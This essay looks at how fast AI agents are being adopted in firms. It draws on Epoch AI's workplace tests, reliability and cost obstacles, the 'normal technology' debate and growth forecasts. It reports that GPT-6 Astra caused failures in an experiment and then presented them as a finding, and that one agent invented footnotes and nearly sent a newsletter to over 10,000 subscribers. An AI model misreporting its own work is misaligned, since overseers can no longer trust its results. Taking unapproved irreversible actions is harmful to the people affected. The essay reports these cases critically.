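AI companies often support their forecasts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. OpenAI's GDPval contains realistic tasks from many occupations, and by early 2026 the company's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it. But companies were still not replacing many experts.

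In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three tasks from the organization's own work. He first asked for a copy of an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable numbers. Claude Code built a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. He then asked Claude for a newsletter article based on data he supplied. After about 40 comments over two rounds, he still preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

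The dullest task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter and the website, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. Another copied it but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Ho put the chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2026 at 5 percent for the article and 10 percent for each of the other tasks. He expected the chance for each task to reach 50 percent between late 2027 and early 2029. He also expected to keep his job beyond those dates, because people move on to whatever AI still does badly.

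In October 2026 Epoch ran a larger test, in which six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff, and a score of 100 percent means that it could hand the task over to a model.

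The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures, which it had caused, as a finding about the models. An error like this is more dangerous than a crash, because a reader who didn't check the set-up could believe the result.

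Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a firm can hand its work over to a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised professional work that would "match industry standards", which may be true in some industries but was not at Epoch.

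Eleven tasks at Epoch, one small research organization, are a small sample. A single attempt without help is also a harder test than most office work, where colleagues correct each other's drafts. But Epoch's staff are enthusiastic and skilled users of AI, so most firms would probably get less out of the same models.

These results still don't imply that adoption will be slow, because a model's usefulness can jump when it passes the required standard. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and a model's score on each rises from 60 to 95 percent over two years. Under Epoch's rule, it still couldn't take over any of them, but another five points would let it take over all ten. Usage could therefore stay flat for years while models improve, then rise quickly.

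Epoch has already seen this happen with one task. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Headsets also improved between 2016 and 2025, but most people still didn't use them. The chart task is only one example, but it is what we would expect to see if poor quality rather than weak demand were holding agents back.

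### What slows agents down inside a firm

Long tasks are hard for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never catches its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task correctly 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). Getting 99.5 percent of steps right raises that to about 90 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, since real agents catch some of their mistakes and some mistakes don't matter, but a small gain in reliability can matter more to a firm than a large gain in intelligence.

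A firm can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do. Ho's agent could have prepared the newsletter without having permission to publish it. But then someone has to review and publish the draft, and if the agent needs approval at every risky step, that person may save little time. To save more time, the firm has to give more access to a system whose errors it can't yet predict.

Connecting an agent to a firm's other software is often harder than it looks. Many firms keep records in old programs designed for a person using a mouse. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that the tasks agents can complete by looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than the tasks they can complete in their strongest areas.

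Firms also remain responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but an agent that can sign contracts or change medical records could cause much larger losses.

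Cost rules out some uses even when the agent works. By Info-Tech's figures, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, so a task in which it reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $25. That is a low price for a contract review that would take a lawyer two hours, but too much for a customer's question that a clerk could answer in five minutes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that the best models already cost too much for many tasks, and expect AI's effects to become more uneven. Firms can use cheaper models for simple questions, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of any given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. So cost is probably the most temporary of these obstacles.

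### Shared standards and data

A firm can benefit from an agent even if no other firm has one, so firms don't face the coordination problem that kept groups of friends from adopting VR. But agents may become more useful as more firms adopt them.

Shared standards reduce the work of connecting AI agents to business software. If 10 companies sell agents and firms use 200 different business programs, developers have to build 2,000 connections to link every agent to every program separately. With one standard, each agent and each program needs to support it only once, which takes 210 implementations. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Each new program that supports it makes compatible agents more useful, which attracts more customers and gives other software makers a reason to support it too. VR lacked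 this advantage because developers usually had to adapt a game for each kind of headset.

Shared data could have a similar effect, since a company whose agents handle refunds for a thousand shops sees more unusual cases than any one shop does. This effect is harder to achieve because firms guard their records, and the main AI companies promise not to train models on business customers' data by default. Within a firm, however, one department's cleaned-up records help the next department that wants an agent.

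These effects are weaker than those of a social network, and they bring a shared risk. After several AI vendors had outages at around the same time in the summer of 2026, Info-Tech warned firms that using more than one vendor may not protect them, because the vendors can depend on the same clouds and networks.

### Will agents spread like electricity?

The best-known argument for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate intelligent species. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the slower process in which people adopt the products and organizations change to use them. They argue that better models speed up the early stages, but people and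 institutions set the pace of the later ones, which could take decades.

Their historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened, electricity did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came after owners redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers to suit it, which better motors could not have done for them.

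Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect AI to change work most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect that the doctor already suspected an infection.

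The Census figures fit this account well, since AI use has risen slowly and most firms use it in only a few functions. Workers' own use of AI fits it less well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employees used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some of these employees used AI without any decision by the firm.

The main counterargument is that AI agents might be able to reorganize an office themselves, which electric motors could not do for a factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Earlier AI products took a lot of work to fit into a company, but he expected later ones to behave like a remote employee who can join a company, read its files, use its programs and ask questions. If so, firms would need much less reorganization, and the value of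 AI could jump when such agents arrive. Agents could also build the connections to old software and write down undocumented procedures. Firms would not have to wait for enough trained workers, as they did with earlier technologies. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

Epoch's test came close to testing this idea, because the models got a new employee's access and instructions, and none of them did well enough. New employees also make mistakes, but then they learn. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improve when they play the same complex board game repeatedly. A board game is a poor substitute for an office, but an agent would have to learn a firm's unwritten habits to adapt by itself.

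Models do improve quickly between releases. Mantell and Stewart write that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. A firm may therefore get a much better agent next year even if this year's agent learns nothing on the job.

There is some evidence of fast change outside software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's engineers had moved most of their use of its products from ChatGPT to its agent, Codex, by December 2025. Its legal, finance and recruiting staff did the same about four months later, around April 2026. Other firms will probably take longer, because OpenAI makes the agent, pays far less than the market price for it, and has staff who want it to succeed. Share of use also exaggerates the change, because an agent produces far more text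 than a person would ask for in a chat.

The two sides differ most on authority. Even a perfect agent can't give itself permission to approve loans, accept legal responsibility for a mistake, or persuade a department head to give up staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where those decisions cause the delay, but weaker where the delay is technical work that agents can do. Agents may also spread even if established firms don't adapt, because new firms designed around agents could take their customers. Allen cites studies showing that young firms are active users of AI and that AI-related business formation jumped in 2023.

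In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who studies AI at work, judged the new model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But Mollick pointed out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, a limit that applies to either view.

Firm surveys could help settle the argument. If agents can do the adapting, AI use should rise soon after a much better model comes out, even in old firms with messy records. If adoption depends on how quickly organizations change, use should rise slowly however capable the models are, and new firms should stay well ahead of old ones in the same industry. The Census Bureau already asks the right questions every two weeks, but it would need to publish the answers by firm age.

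### Forecasts of economic growth

A growth forecast multiplies an adoption forecast by an estimate of what each use is worth, so an error in either one carries through to the result. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this explicit in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates the gain in productivity as

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take on about 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of 0.66 percent, which would be too small to see in the economic statistics when spread over ten years.

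Goldman Sachs economists were far more optimistic, estimating in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years and annual US productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points. This forecast is hard to score because the ten years start only once adoption is widespread. With 20 percent of American firms using AI, people could reasonably argue that this period hasn't started yet.

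Acemoglu's forecast may already be too low. In spring 2026, American workers reported that generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours. Labor accounts for roughly 60 percent of the economy's costs, so if that time went into equally valuable work, output would be about 1.3 percent higher, twice Acemoglu's ten-year figure. But workers may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they believed AI had sped them up and it had slowed them down. Workers may also not spend the saved time on more work. If either problem halved the gain, it would still about equal Acemoglu's ten-year total, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

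Building AI also adds to GDP, separately from any gain from using it, but it can add much less than companies invest. Imports don't count toward American GDP, so if a company spends $100 billion on a data center and $70 billion of that pays for equipment from abroad, the project adds only $30 billion.

In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that official figures understate annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by chip designers such as Nvidia, which rely on other companies to manufacture their chips. Correcting this would make the AI boom look larger, but the added growth would reflect sales of AI hardware and not what buyers do with it.

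Spending like this raises output whether or not the product succeeds. Reality Labs' engineers, studios and laboratories added to GDP while Meta was paying for them, even though most of the headsets they produced went unused.
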